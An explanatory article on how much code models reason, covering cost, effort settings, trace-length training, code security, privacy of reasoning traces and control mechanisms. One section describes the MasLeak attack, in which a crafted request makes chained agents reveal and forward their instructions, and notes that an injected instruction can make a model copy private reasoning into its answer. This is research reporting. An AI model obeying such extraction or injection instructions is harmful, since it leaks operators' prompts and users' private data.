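# Controlling how much language models reason when they write code

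## What do fast and slow generation mean for a code model?

Large language models can write programs from a description in ordinary language, and many can first generate a reasoning trace, which is text where the model restates the task, tries out methods and revises drafts. Fast generation means writing the code with little or no trace, and slow generation means writing a long trace first. A trace can make the program more likely to work, but it takes time and costs money, and the large AI companies now offer a setting that raises or lowers the amount of reasoning. Reasoning depth means how much step-by-step work a model does before it answers. *Reasoning as a Resource* (Li and Wang, 2025) uses the term in this sense for code models and measures it by the length of the trace.

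### Tokens, time and money

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short units such as a common word, a piece of a longer word or a bracket. A line of Python is often eight or ten tokens. To produce each token, the model uses the user's request and everything it has written so far to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again.

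A language model generates tokens one after another, so a longer text takes longer to arrive. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) estimates a user's waiting time by dividing the number of generated tokens, including those in the reasoning trace, by the model's speed in tokens per second.

The price of a response also depends on its token count, because companies that sell access to models charge by the token. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output even though its programming interface does not show them to the customer. According to its guide for developers, the reasoning behind a response can take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. The reasoning trace also counts toward the maximum length of the response. If a model reaches that limit while it is still writing the trace, the customer pays for the reasoning and receives no code.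 Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, call this failure overflow. OpenAI advises developers who are starting out to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output together.

Extra text can help because it lets a model do more calculation before it writes the code. A model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token, whether the token is a closing bracket or the first word of an algorithm, so if it starts straight away with the first line of a function, it has done very little calculation to choose a method. In a trace, each intermediate result becomes part of the text that later calculations use. The model can then build on good ideas and drop bad ones before they end up in the program.

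### One small task

Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026) describe a case that illustrates the difference in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*. The task, from a set of 164 short programming problems called HumanEval Pro, is to write a function that returns the two closest numbers in a list. Given 1, 5, 2 and 2.3, it should return 2 and 2.3. One reasonable method is to sort the list, which puts the closest numbers next to each other, and then return the neighbouring pair with the smallest gap.

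The model was Qwen3-32B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2025. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it, and with 32 billion parameters it is small beside the leading commercial systems. It solved the problem with a function of 12 lines and 103 tokens. Before that function it wrote a trace of 7,430 tokens, or about 72 tokens of reasoning for every token of program. Huang and colleagues sorted the trace by the kind of work it contained:

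| Work in the trace | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Revising code | 2,923 | 39% |
| Drafting code | 1,541 | 21% |
| Selecting a method | 1,496 | 20% |
| Understanding the task | 1,175 | 16% |
| Checking the solution | 211 | 3% |
| Writing the solution | 84 | 1% |

At an assumed speed of 100 tokens per second, the function alone would take about one second to generate. With the trace before it, the wait would be about 75 seconds. The model spends most of that time drafting and redrafting code, and the complete function already appears in the trace 211 tokens before the trace ends.

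This case is extreme. The same model's median trace on HumanEval Pro was 3,318 tokens, less than half as long, and Huang and colleagues warn that one example does not show that later reasoning is generally unnecessary. The example also does not show whether the model would have solved this problem without the trace.

Commercial models produce long traces on easy questions too. *Thinking*, Google's guide to reasoning in its Gemini models, gives an example in which a model used 886 of 1,525 tokens on reasoning about the equation x² + 4x + 4 = 0, whose only solution is −2. In a summary of the reasoning from another run, the model finds the answer by factoring, then confirms it with the quadratic formula, by completing the square, and by substitution.

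### From worked examples to effort settings

Language models were writing intermediate text before reasoning models existed. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, mentions the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues, who had language models write out intermediate computations, with a particular focus on programs. Chain-of-thought prompting spread more widely. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues placed a few worked examples in the prompt, each with a question, the steps towards the answer and the answer itself. The model then followed the same pattern on a new question. Eight examples were enough for PaLM 540B, a Google model, to reach the best accuracy then known on a set of mathematical word problems. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the instruction "Let's think step by step"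 also triggers a chain of thought, without any examples.

Prompting did not change the model itself, and the person writing the prompt decided whether it should reason. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced o1, a model that OpenAI had instead trained to use a chain of thought. The training used reinforcement learning, a method in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. o1's accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent on each question. On contest problems from the website Codeforces, it reached the 89th percentile of human competitors, compared with the 11th for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training.

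The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1 and published its training method. Raschka explains in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that the central reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Code suits this method because a computer can check a program by running tests on it. DeepSeek did not grade the content of the reasoning trace, yet the model learned to backtrack and correct itself. R1 was separate from DeepSeek's ordinary model. It wrote at length even in reply to simple requests and had no built-in way to turn the reasoning off.

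Qwen3 put both behaviours into one model with an on/off switch. OpenAI's o3-mini, from early 2025, already had finer settings, with three levels of "reasoning effort". *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) describes low as the setting for speed, high as the setting for harder problems but with a longer wait, and medium as the default in ChatGPT.

Such effort settings are now standard. A developer picks a named or numbered level, and the model is trained to do more or less work accordingly. OpenAI's levels run from none to max, though each model accepts only some of them. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for developers, lists five levels from low to max and describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Google's earlier Gemini models took a budget of reasoning tokens, which Google replaced with levels from Gemini 3 onwards. Users of the Claude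 chat application have a similar menu beside the send button, where Anthropic warns that higher effort takes longer and uses up their usage allowance sooner.

Some of the strongest models no longer offer fast generation in the strict sense. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests that set effort to none, and reasoning is always on in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Their fastest setting is low effort, at which they may still write a reasoning trace if the problem is hard enough. Results from a Qwen3 model with reasoning switched off therefore do not apply directly to a current model at low effort.

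### The comparison with human thought

The words "fast" and "slow" come from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularized the division of human thought into System 1, which is quick, automatic and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and takes deliberate effort. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) applies both names to the output of language models, and Li and Wang write of "fast thinking" and "slow thinking" in code models. When OpenAI introduced o1, it compared the model's chain of thought to the way a person may think for a long time before answering a difficult question.

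Fast and slow generation correspond only loosely to Kahneman's two systems. His systems differ in kind, whereas a language model produces both its reasoning trace and its program with the same network, one token at a time. In slow generation, the model produces more tokens. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* reports that some reasoning models can already produce both fast and slow outputs without further training, and that the two differ consistently in their opening words.

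Fast generation also does not rule out reasoning. Twist and colleagues point out that a model with its reasoning trace switched off may still do hidden computation and may put reasoning-like text in the answer itself.

The human tone of a trace isn't good evidence of human-like thought either, since developers have partly put it there. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an earlier version of the model wrote traces that were hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek then collected thousands of examples of a conversational, human-like thinking process and used them in training R1. Huang and colleagues caution that a passage that checks a draft does not show that the model internally checked anything. Raschka compares the term "reasoning model" with "neural network", which nobody should take as a literal description of a brain.

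### Measures and tests

Researchers usually judge generated code by running it against tests. The standard measure is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves with a single generated solution. Huang and colleagues measured an average pass@1 of 76.5% for Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on, or about 125 of the 164 problems in HumanEval Pro. Because a model picks tokens partly at random, it can pass a problem on one run and fail it on the next, so they ran every task five times. With only 164 problems, a gap of one or two percentage points between single runs means little.

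pass@1 leaves out how much text the model needed. Twist and colleagues therefore also report tokens per correct answer:

tokens per correct answer = all tokens generated across a set of tasks ÷ number of tasks solved

Failed attempts count towards the total, so a model that averages 10,000 tokens per task and solves half of them uses 20,000 tokens per correct answer. For Qwen3-8B, a smaller relative of the model in the example above, Twist and colleagues found about 32,000 tokens per correct answer with reasoning and 8,100 without, averaged over six sets of tasks. The measure is best read alongside pass@1, because a model can score well on it by solving the easy tasks with few tokens and failing the hard ones. Comparisons are also safest within one model, since different models split text into tokens differently.

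Both measures at first mostly concerned single programs. Much programming work now goes through coding agents, which are models that work in a loop of reading files, editing them, running commands and looking at the results. Each turn of the loop is a new call to the model, and at each call the model processes the history again. If every call adds 2,000 tokens, the history holds 20,000 tokens after ten calls, but the model has processed 110,000 tokens of input (2,000, then 4,000, and so on up to 20,000). Sun and colleagues include this input in their costs, along with the reasoning and the visible output. An effort setting also affects more in an agent than in a single answer. According to Anthropic's guide, lower effort brings fewer and terser tool calls, which are the model's requests to run a command or open a file.

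Four kinds of test supply most of the evidence on reasoning depth in code:

- Short functions: the model writes one or two functions from a description, as in HumanEval, MBPP and their harder "Pro" versions.
- Contest problems: the model solves puzzles from programming competitions, where finding the algorithm is usually the hard part, as in LiveCodeBench and CodeContests.
- Repository issues: an agent receives an existing software project and a problem to resolve, and has to change the right files, as in SWE-Bench Pro.
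- Terminal tasks: an agent completes a job by typing commands into a computer, as in the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1.

Scores on tests with agents depend on both the model and the scaffold, the program that runs the loop and passes commands back and forth. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised version of the repository test with 642 tasks, reports results for each combination of model, scaffold and effort setting. Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab, resolved 84.1% of the tasks under one scaffold and 91.6% under another at the same effort setting. For Kimi K3, a stronger open-weight model, changing the scaffold moved the score by only 1.7 points.

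## Why treat reasoning depth as a resource?

An effort setting lets a developer choose how much a model reasons, but comes with no guidance on which level to pick. In June 2025, Li and Wang, computer scientists at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, argued that people who build and use code models should make this choice deliberately, because reasoning is a limited resource like memory or computing time. They presented the argument that October at a workshop of SPLASH, a conference on programming languages and software. Their position paper also sets out a research agenda. They ran no experiments, so their claims depend on the work they cite and on other researchers' findings.

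### The three claims

Li and Wang begin with training data. Public source code is limited, so developers also train code models on programs written by other models, often with a reasoning trace attached. From the trace, the new model can learn how to arrive at a program as well as what a finished program looks like. Li and Wang dispute the assumption that longer traces are always better. They would attach short traces to tasks that only need a familiar pattern, and long ones to complex algorithms and security-critical code.

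They also want benchmarks to report waiting time and token counts beside pass@1, and to record the traces. With the traces, an evaluator could compare the quality of the reasoning with the quality of the code:

| | Right code | Wrong code |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | The ideal case | The model generalized too little, or made an error in carrying out its plan |
| Unsound reasoning | Overfitting, memorization or luck | Failure throughout |

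pass@1 counts everything in the left-hand column as a success. A model that has memorized a well-known problem can write the right program after a wrong explanation, and it may then fail on a slightly different problem. The top right cell matters for reasoning depth, because a model that has already found the right method may gain more from testing its code than from thinking about the method for longer.

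The table is useful only once someone has graded the traces, and Li and Wang do not explain how to grade them. Outsiders often cannot even see the traces. Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) left the GPT and Gemini models out of *SecReason*, a study of security in generated code, because those models' APIs return only summaries of the reasoning.

The third claim is about products. Li and Wang propose a controller that gives each request a token budget based on its difficulty and the company's own limits, such as a maximum cost per request or a waiting time that 95% of requests must not exceed. The controller would allow almost no reasoning for completing a line of routine code and a lot for designing an algorithm. It would also consider security, because Li and Wang believe a long trace can reveal confidential material.

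### When is more reasoning worth its cost?

Li and Wang want coding agents that "think deep when necessary", but they do not define when it is necessary. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991) offers a definition. It considers how a program with limited time, such as a chess program, should decide whether to keep calculating or make its move. The value of a computation is the improvement it is expected to make to the final move, minus the resources it uses, mostly time. The program should continue only while that value is positive. A calculation that cannot change the move has no benefit, however much it reveals about the position. De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths applied the idea to language models in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), training them with a reward that penalizes unnecessary reasoning.

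For a code model, the rule is to reason for another k tokens only if

V × (q − p) > k × (c + w ÷ s)

Here p is the chance that the program would be right if the model wrote it now, and q is the expected chance after k more tokens of reasoning. V is how much more a right program is worth than a wrong one. The price of a token is c, the cost of one second of waiting is w, and the model's speed in tokens per second is s.

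The following numbers are invented. A working function is worth $2 more to a programmer than a broken one. Tokens cost $10 per million, the model writes 100 tokens per second, and the programmer's time is worth $36 an hour, or one cent per second. A block of 2,000 reasoning tokens then costs 2 cents for the tokens and 20 cents for the 20 seconds of waiting.

| Reasoning tokens | Chance of a right program | Expected gain | Cost if the programmer waits | Cost if nobody waits |
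|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2,000 | 60% → 80% | $0.40 | $0.22 | $0.02 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 80% → 88% | $0.16 | $0.22 | $0.02 |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | 88% → 91% | $0.06 | $0.22 | $0.02 |
| 6,000 to 8,000 | 91% → 91.5% | $0.01 | $0.22 | $0.02 |

The model should stop after 2,000 tokens if the programmer is waiting, because the second block costs more than it is worth, but it should continue to 6,000 if the job runs overnight. If a wrong program would cost $200 instead of $2, even the last block would be worth a dollar, and the model should keep reasoning even while the programmer waits.

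The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows p and q in advance. It also considers only the benefit of the next block. If a model needs 4,000 tokens to find an algorithm and the first 2,000 bring no improvement, a model following the rule would never start. Russell and Wefald used such one-step estimates as a simplification, because evaluating every possible sequence of calculations would itself take too much time.

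Real agents can show a similar flattening. In *GameASG-Bench* (2026), the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to build 47 computer games. It completed 7 at low effort, 19 at high and 18 at maximum. High effort used about 100,000 more reasoning tokens per game than low, and maximum used another 51,000 on top of that, although the games did pass a larger share of the individual checks at maximum than at high. On easy tasks, extra reasoning may not help at all. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 received full marks at all five effort levels for rebuilding the core of a business-management program. The cost rose from $1.00 at the lowest level to $4.79 at the highest, and the time from about three and a half minutes to 24.

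### Rival views

Some researchers see little reason to limit reasoning. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) tested models on extremely hard contest problems and found that pass@1 rose with longer reasoning, even for the most capable models, including OpenAI's o4-mini at high effort and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper concludes that extra computation still brings gains and that developers can confidently pursue more of them. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) makes a similar case for agents. When Claude Opus 4.7 moved from high effort to the next level up, its average score rose from 41.0 to 41.8, and the median cost in the basic set-up rose by about 9%. Many of the failures at high effort involved software that would not install or start, which the paper considers the kind of mistake that more deliberation catches.

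In terms of the rule, people who hold this view think V is large and the chance of success is still rising. That is plausible for an olympiad problem or a product that must work the first time. But the evidence for agents is thin, because that comparison covers two neighbouring effort levels with about six runs per condition.

Others would leave the decision to the model. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes training methods that use examples with reasoning of different lengths, so that a model learns to be brief on simple questions and thorough on complex ones. Li and Wang support such methods and cite two, AdaCoT and AdaptThink, as existing mechanisms their controller could use. But they reject a purely automatic approach because they also want budgets to follow a company's limits on time, cost and risk. The formula supports them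 on this point. A model may be able to estimate from the task how much reasoning will help, but it has no information about how long the programmer is willing to wait or how much harm a bug would do unless somebody provides it. There is a separate dispute over who should provide that information and who should make the final decision.

A third group would skip the long reasoning trace and rely on running the code. *SCGAgent* (Saul, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 as a non-reasoning model. The model writes a draft and a set of tests. It then predicts which kinds of security flaw the draft might contain, looks up guidelines that the researchers wrote for those flaws, and revises the code one guideline at a time, rerunning the tests after each revision. The share of programs that were both working and secure rose from 61% to about 76%. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini reached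 67%, or 75% when the prompt included a reminder about security.

The researchers say their workflow recreates the benefits of reasoning models without using one. It still does a lot of computation, because every check and revision is another call to the model, but this work moves from the reasoning trace to steps where the computer can report an actual error. The workflow was not effective with reasoning models, apparently because they wrote worse tests, so the result does not carry over to current systems, nearly all of which reason.

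### Trace length in training data

Li and Wang base their claim about training data mainly on AdaCoT and AdaptThink, which they say match the usual accuracy with 50 to 70% fewer tokens. Those savings come from models that have learned when to reason, so they do not show what happens when developers train a code model on shorter traces. Other researchers have tested that on small models.

Some reasoning does seem better than none. *SpecProbe* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open-weight model, to write specifications, which are statements about what code should do that a computer can check. Training on the correct specifications alone brought little improvement on most of the four software projects tested, and on one the score fell from 10.6% to 7.0%. With reasoning traces in the training data, performance was 2.5 to 6 times as high.

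The traces do not have to stay at full length. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning the Unsurprising*, started from traces that DeepSeek-R1 had written for contest problems and shortened them in two stages. First, a language model saw only the problem and its solution and wrote a short, direct explanation. With that explanation as a guide, the model deleted steps from the original trace that did not contribute to the solution, without rewording the rest. In the second stage, the researchers calculated how surprising the first word of each remaining step was:

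surprisal = −log(probability that the model gave to that token)

A predictable opening suggests that a reasoning step only continues or repeats earlier ones, while a surprising opening often marks a new idea. One study removed the least surprising steps from each reasoning trace until it fitted a token budget, then trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on the shortened traces. On recent LiveCodeBench problems, the default 7-billion-parameter model solved 36.19% on the first attempt and generated 23.5% fewer tokens than the strongest competing method.

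In *SEER*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model generate several solutions to each training problem. They kept the shortest correct one and discarded traces above a length limit they calculated separately for each dataset. After training on its own short traces, the model reasoned 34.6% less on average across four sets of software tasks, and its accuracy stayed the same or improved.

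Part of the benefit came from fewer endless loops. Before this training, the model had reached the 16,384-token limit on 52.7% of LiveCodeBench problems. Across all the models in the study, 86% of the responses that reached the token limit were repeating the same passage. Training on long examples can cause this repetition in small models. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), which is not specific to code, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on long DeepSeek traces failed mostly through repetition. One response contained the word "wait" 577 times and never reached an answer.

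Some evidence supports Li and Wang's suggestion of matching length to difficulty. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that covers more than code, describes an inverted U in which accuracy is lower when training traces are too short or too long. The best length increases with the difficulty of the task and decreases as the model becomes more capable. Traces that suit a small model may therefore be too long for a stronger one, which makes a single schedule for all models less attractive. A developer also needs some way to measure difficulty. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), choosing training questions by the length of their answers worked well for mathematics and science, while choosing them by estimated difficulty worked relatively well for code too.

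A direct test of Li and Wang's first claim would train the same model three times on the same programming problems, once with only short traces, once with only long traces, and once with trace lengths matched to difficulty. Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Huang, Liu and colleagues made that comparison. Their results show that developers can shorten traces for small models without losing accuracy, which is a weaker claim, and provide little evidence about the strongest current models.

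### Does more reasoning produce safer code?

A program can pass every functional test and still be insecure. For example, a document import tool may handle ordinary archives correctly but let a specially crafted one overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Li and Wang would have models reason more on security-critical work, which assumes that more reasoning makes such flaws less likely.

Comparisons between models suggest that reasoning helps them write secure code. Veracode (2025), which sells tools for finding security flaws, tested new models on 80 programming tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote secure code in 70% of them, compared with 52% for GPT-5-chat, which does not reason. In *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), Veracode reported a smaller gap across many models, averaging 56% for reasoning models and 51% for the others. The company suggests that reasoning works like an internal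 code review. But the models also differ in their training, and Veracode names security training by OpenAI as another likely cause of GPT-5's lead.

High effort is not enough to make models write secure code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading agents 450 tasks based on real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the software should do but never mentioned security. Every model ran at its highest effort setting, and five of the six produced working code on roughly 90% of the tasks. The best model, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on only 25.1%. It also took the fewest turns, and three models that took about twice as many did worse.

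One of the failures shows that a model can put a lot of work into the wrong thing. Kimi K3 had to write a service that imports files in YAML, a common format for settings and other data. It read eleven other files, wrote 207 lines of code, and built its own test program, which it expanded from 27 to 33 checks after finding and fixing a bug. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it used the default YAML reader, which executes instructions hidden in an uploaded file. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe reader for the same task.

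Wu and colleagues then repeated the tasks with four of the models and added one sentence asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities:

| Model | Working and secure, no reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The sentence raised scores by 15 to 21 points for three of the models, even though effort was already at its maximum, so what the models reasoned about made a large difference.

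A mention of security in the trace is not a reliable sign of secure code either. Han and colleagues examined six open-weight reasoning models on 173 tasks. Even when a trace contained words such as "secure" or "vulnerability", between 5% and 61% of the working programs were insecure, depending on the model and the set of tasks. In one task, Qwen3.6-35B had to build a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix supplied by the user. Early in its trace, it listed # and ? as characters that would make a prefix invalid. It then drafted a check that looked only for slashes and empty text, and accepted it after a review. An attacker could enter "evil.com#" and redirect the request to another site. This trace contains both sound and unsound reasoning, so it would be hard to place in a single cell of Li and Wang's table.

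Han and colleagues also built a tool that scans code as it appears in the trace and inserts a warning when it finds a flaw. They tested it with two models on tasks where the code had previously been insecure. The share of runs that ended in secure, working code rose from below 15% to between 73% and 98%. The models could act on the warning because they usually finished their drafts well before the end of the trace. Without a warning, they often used the remaining tokens to approve the flaw.

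Training can also improve what a model considers. *SecPI* (2026) trained QwQ-32B, an older open-weight reasoning model, to think about security without being asked, and found that better security reasoning in the trace went together with safer code. Asking an agent to plan ahead has had less effect. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), agents listed the types of weakness a task might involve before writing the code. Slightly more of their solutions were both correct and secure, but fewer worked overall.

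More effort does help when the task is to find flaws. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 20% of tasks without reasoning, 63.3% at high effort and 58.3% at maximum, with a spending limit of $2 per task. In *SWE-Test* (2026), the open-weight model GLM-5.1 found 25% of vulnerabilities at low effort and 38.3% at high when it could see the results of its attempts. Without that feedback, it found 6.7% at low effort, 3.3% at medium and 18.3% at high, in 60 trials at each level.

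Together, these results suggest that reasoning makes code safer mainly when something such as the task, a reminder or a warning directs it towards security. This is still a guess, because there seems to be no published experiment that varies one model's effort setting and measures the security of its code.

### Do traces leak private material?

Li and Wang also see the reasoning trace as a security risk. They write that a system called MasLeak showed how unrestricted reasoning can reveal proprietary logic when several agents work together. Their citation for this claim is to a different paper, about using language models to test image-recognition systems. They probably meant to cite *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced MasLeak and lists both Li and Wang as co-authors.

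In the MasLeak attack, the attacker sends a carefully worded request to a system of several agents and sees only the final agent's output, so the attack does not depend on reading a reasoning trace. The request tells each agent to reveal its instructions, keep what earlier agents have revealed, and pass everything on, much as a computer worm spreads through a network. In most cases, the attack recovered the agents' instructions with a success rate of 87% and the layout of the system with 92%. These leaks are serious, but they concern how a company has set up its agents. Li and Wang cite MasLeak for the statement that traces can leak information even when a company filters the final output, but in MasLeak the information escapes through the final output.

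Other studies better support the concern. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested open models as personal assistants with access to details such as a user's age and health. In one experiment, they fixed the length of the reasoning trace by inserting a word such as "Wait" if a model tried to stop early and ending the reasoning at the limit. When they raised the length from 175 to 1,050 tokens, three models became about 10 percentage points better at protecting private data in their final answers, but private details appeared in the traces about 12 points more often. The longer reasoning made the models more reluctant to share anything, including information that the task required.

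Later work has also found that reasoning can reduce leaks in answers while exposing sensitive information in traces. In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025), turning reasoning on reduced the leak rate in four models' final answers from 89.4% to 81.4%, but some traces revealed a sensitive conclusion that the answer had left out. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) tested whether models would disclose confidential records about other people. Turning reasoning on reduced the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that leaked records from 55% to 42%, but the leak rate was 65% when traces were also counted. Instructing models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference.

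The privacy risk depends on who can read the trace. If a company stores it in a log, shows it to customers or passes it to another agent, the private details go with it. Hiding the trace reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Green and colleagues found that a simple malicious instruction in the input could make a model copy its reasoning into the answer. When they tried removing private details from the reasoning afterwards, the assistants became less useful.

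None of these three studies tested programming, so there is no comparable figure for how often a coding agent copies a password or a company's algorithm into its trace. Li and Wang recommend long, detailed traces for security-critical examples in training data, but they also warn that long traces expose confidential material. A developer who follows both pieces of advice would need to restrict access to the longest traces most tightly.

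## How is a model made to reason for longer or shorter?

A reasoning model marks the start and end of its reasoning with special tokens, and whatever it writes after the closing token is the answer. Software outside the model can control the length of the reasoning by inserting the closing token, or training can change how soon the model tends to generate it.

Raschka explains that a model trained without the markers would probably perform about as well, and that their main use is to let software separate the trace from the answer and hide the trace if necessary. DeepSeek-R1 learned to use them because its training rewarded it for putting the trace between them, as well as for answering correctly.

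Most of the controls also rely on text that users rarely see. A system message contains standing instructions that come before the conversation. A chat template turns the conversation into one text for the model to continue, with labels showing who wrote each part. The template can also supply the first few tokens of the model's reply.

### Asking in the prompt

The simplest control is an instruction in the prompt, such as "think briefly" or "use at most 500 tokens". It works with any model and needs no special software, but its effect depends on how the model has learned to respond to such instructions. In *e1*, Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025) added a line to mathematics problems that asked the model to spend a certain percentage of effort, from 20% to 100%. Early in training, the reasoning traces were about equally long at every percentage. Higher percentages brought longer traces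 and more correct answers only after more reinforcement learning. These models had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, so a much stronger model might follow such a request without special training.

Asking for an exact number of tokens also requires the user to guess how hard the problem is. Five hundred tokens may be plenty for reversing a list but far too few for designing a scheduling algorithm. Aggarwal and Welleck's L1 method trains one version of a model to aim for the requested number and another to treat it as a maximum, but the user still has to guess what number to request. Kleinman and colleagues found that models with token targets spent a larger share of their tokens on easy problems than e1 did.

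Training can also give a special meaning to an instruction that looks like ordinary prompting. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) prints the text that DeepSeek's software adds to the system message in the highest reasoning mode. The text includes the phrase "absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted" and instructs the model to test its logic against edge cases and write down every hypothesis it rejects. DeepSeek had trained its models to reason for longer in this mode, and Raschka points out that the same text would not have the same effect on an arbitrary model.

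### The on/off switch

Qwen3 has a switch that turns reasoning off completely. When a developer uses it, the chat template starts the model's reply with the marker that opens the reasoning, followed immediately by the marker that closes it. The model then continues from text in which the reasoning is already over, so the most likely next words are the start of the answer.

This works because the model was trained on many such replies. Raschka describes how Alibaba first trained Qwen3 to reason at length, then added a stage called Thinking Mode Fusion. This stage used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses. Some examples had a full reasoning trace before the answer, and others had an empty block instead. A later round of reinforcement learning strengthened both behaviours.

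Users can also turn off Qwen3's reasoning with a short command in their message. Raschka calls this command a soft switch because the model has to generate the empty block itself, as it learned to do in training. He calls the template setting a hard switch because the template inserts the block regardless of what the model would generate.

Other open-weight models use almost the same method. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has an "instant" mode that also starts from an empty block. The template for GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, writes only the closing marker. GLM-5 also lets developers turn reasoning on or off for each request in a conversation, so a programmer could turn it on to design a database and then off to rename a variable.

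An empty block stops the model from writing a separate trace, but Twist and colleagues observed that the model can still work through the problem in its answer. The switch also doesn't control how long the model reasons when reasoning is on.

### Cutting the trace short

A hard cut-off limits the length of the reasoning trace. The software counts tokens as the model generates them and, if the trace reaches the budget, ends the reasoning and makes the model answer. In a method called s1, which Kleinman and colleagues used for comparison, the software can also lengthen the trace by adding the word "Wait" if the model is about to stop reasoning too early. This technique is called budget forcing, and Green and colleagues used it in their privacy experiment.

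For code, a cut-off can prevent overflow by reserving part of the output for the program. If a response is limited to 4,000 tokens and the software ends the trace at 3,000, the model has at least 1,000 left for its program. The developer has to estimate how many tokens the trace and the program each need, because a long program may not fit into 1,000 tokens, and the trace may not reach a working method within 3,000.

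When its reasoning is cut off, the model has to answer from an unfinished reasoning trace. Qwen3's software helps by inserting an instruction to stop thinking before the answer begins. According to Raschka, Alibaba did not train the model for such interruptions, and the ability emerged after Thinking Mode Fusion. This may be because the model had practised answering after both full and empty traces, and a partial trace lies between the two.

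NVIDIA trained its open-weight model Nemotron 3 Ultra directly to handle interrupted reasoning. It cut off complete reasoning traces at random token budgets, inserted a closing marker and kept the original final answers. From these examples, the model learned to answer correctly from an incomplete trace. NVIDIA also excluded the inserted marker from the training error. Otherwise, the model would have learned to predict the marker at those random points and might have started to break off its own reasoning mid-thought.

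Nemotron's software prompts the model to finish near the limit, and closes the reasoning trace only if the model is still reasoning. This limit sets when the software intervenes. A developer can combine it with either of the model's two reasoning modes, which influence how much the model reasons on its own.

The main advantage of a hard cut-off is that it limits how long the trace takes and how much it costs. However, because it depends only on the number of tokens, it can stop a model that is about to find the solution as well as one that is repeating itself.

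### Putting a price on tokens

With an effort setting, the model itself decides when to stop, and the setting influences that decision. One way to train this is to make tokens more expensive at some settings than at others. In a generic form, the reward for each attempt is:

reward = correctness − price at this setting × number of tokens

Correctness is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. During training, the prompt contains a label such as "Reasoning effort: low", and the software applies that label's penalty for longer reasoning. The model never receives the penalty as a number, but over many attempts it learns to reason less under one label than under another.

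Kleinman and colleagues start from the same formula. It expresses the trade-off from Russell and Wefald's rule, with the value of a right program set to 1. The invented programmer in the previous section valued a working function at $2. While she waited, 1,000 tokens cost her 11 cents, or 0.055 of that value. If the job ran overnight, they cost 1 cent, or 0.005. With those two prices for low and high effort, a short and a long correct solution earn these rewards:

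| Correct solution | Reward at low effort | Reward at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Short, 2,000 tokens | 1 − 0.11 = 0.89 | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 |
| Long, 10,000 tokens | 1 − 0.55 = 0.45 | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 |

The short solution gets a higher reward at both settings, although the difference is much smaller at high effort. Long reasoning gets a higher reward only on problems where short attempts often fail. Suppose that attempts of 2,000 tokens succeed 60% of the time and attempts of 10,000 tokens succeed 90%. At low effort, the short attempts get an average reward of 0.49 and the long ones 0.35. At high effort, the averages are 0.59 and 0.85. Training therefore pushes the model towards short traces under the "low" label and long traces under the "high" label.

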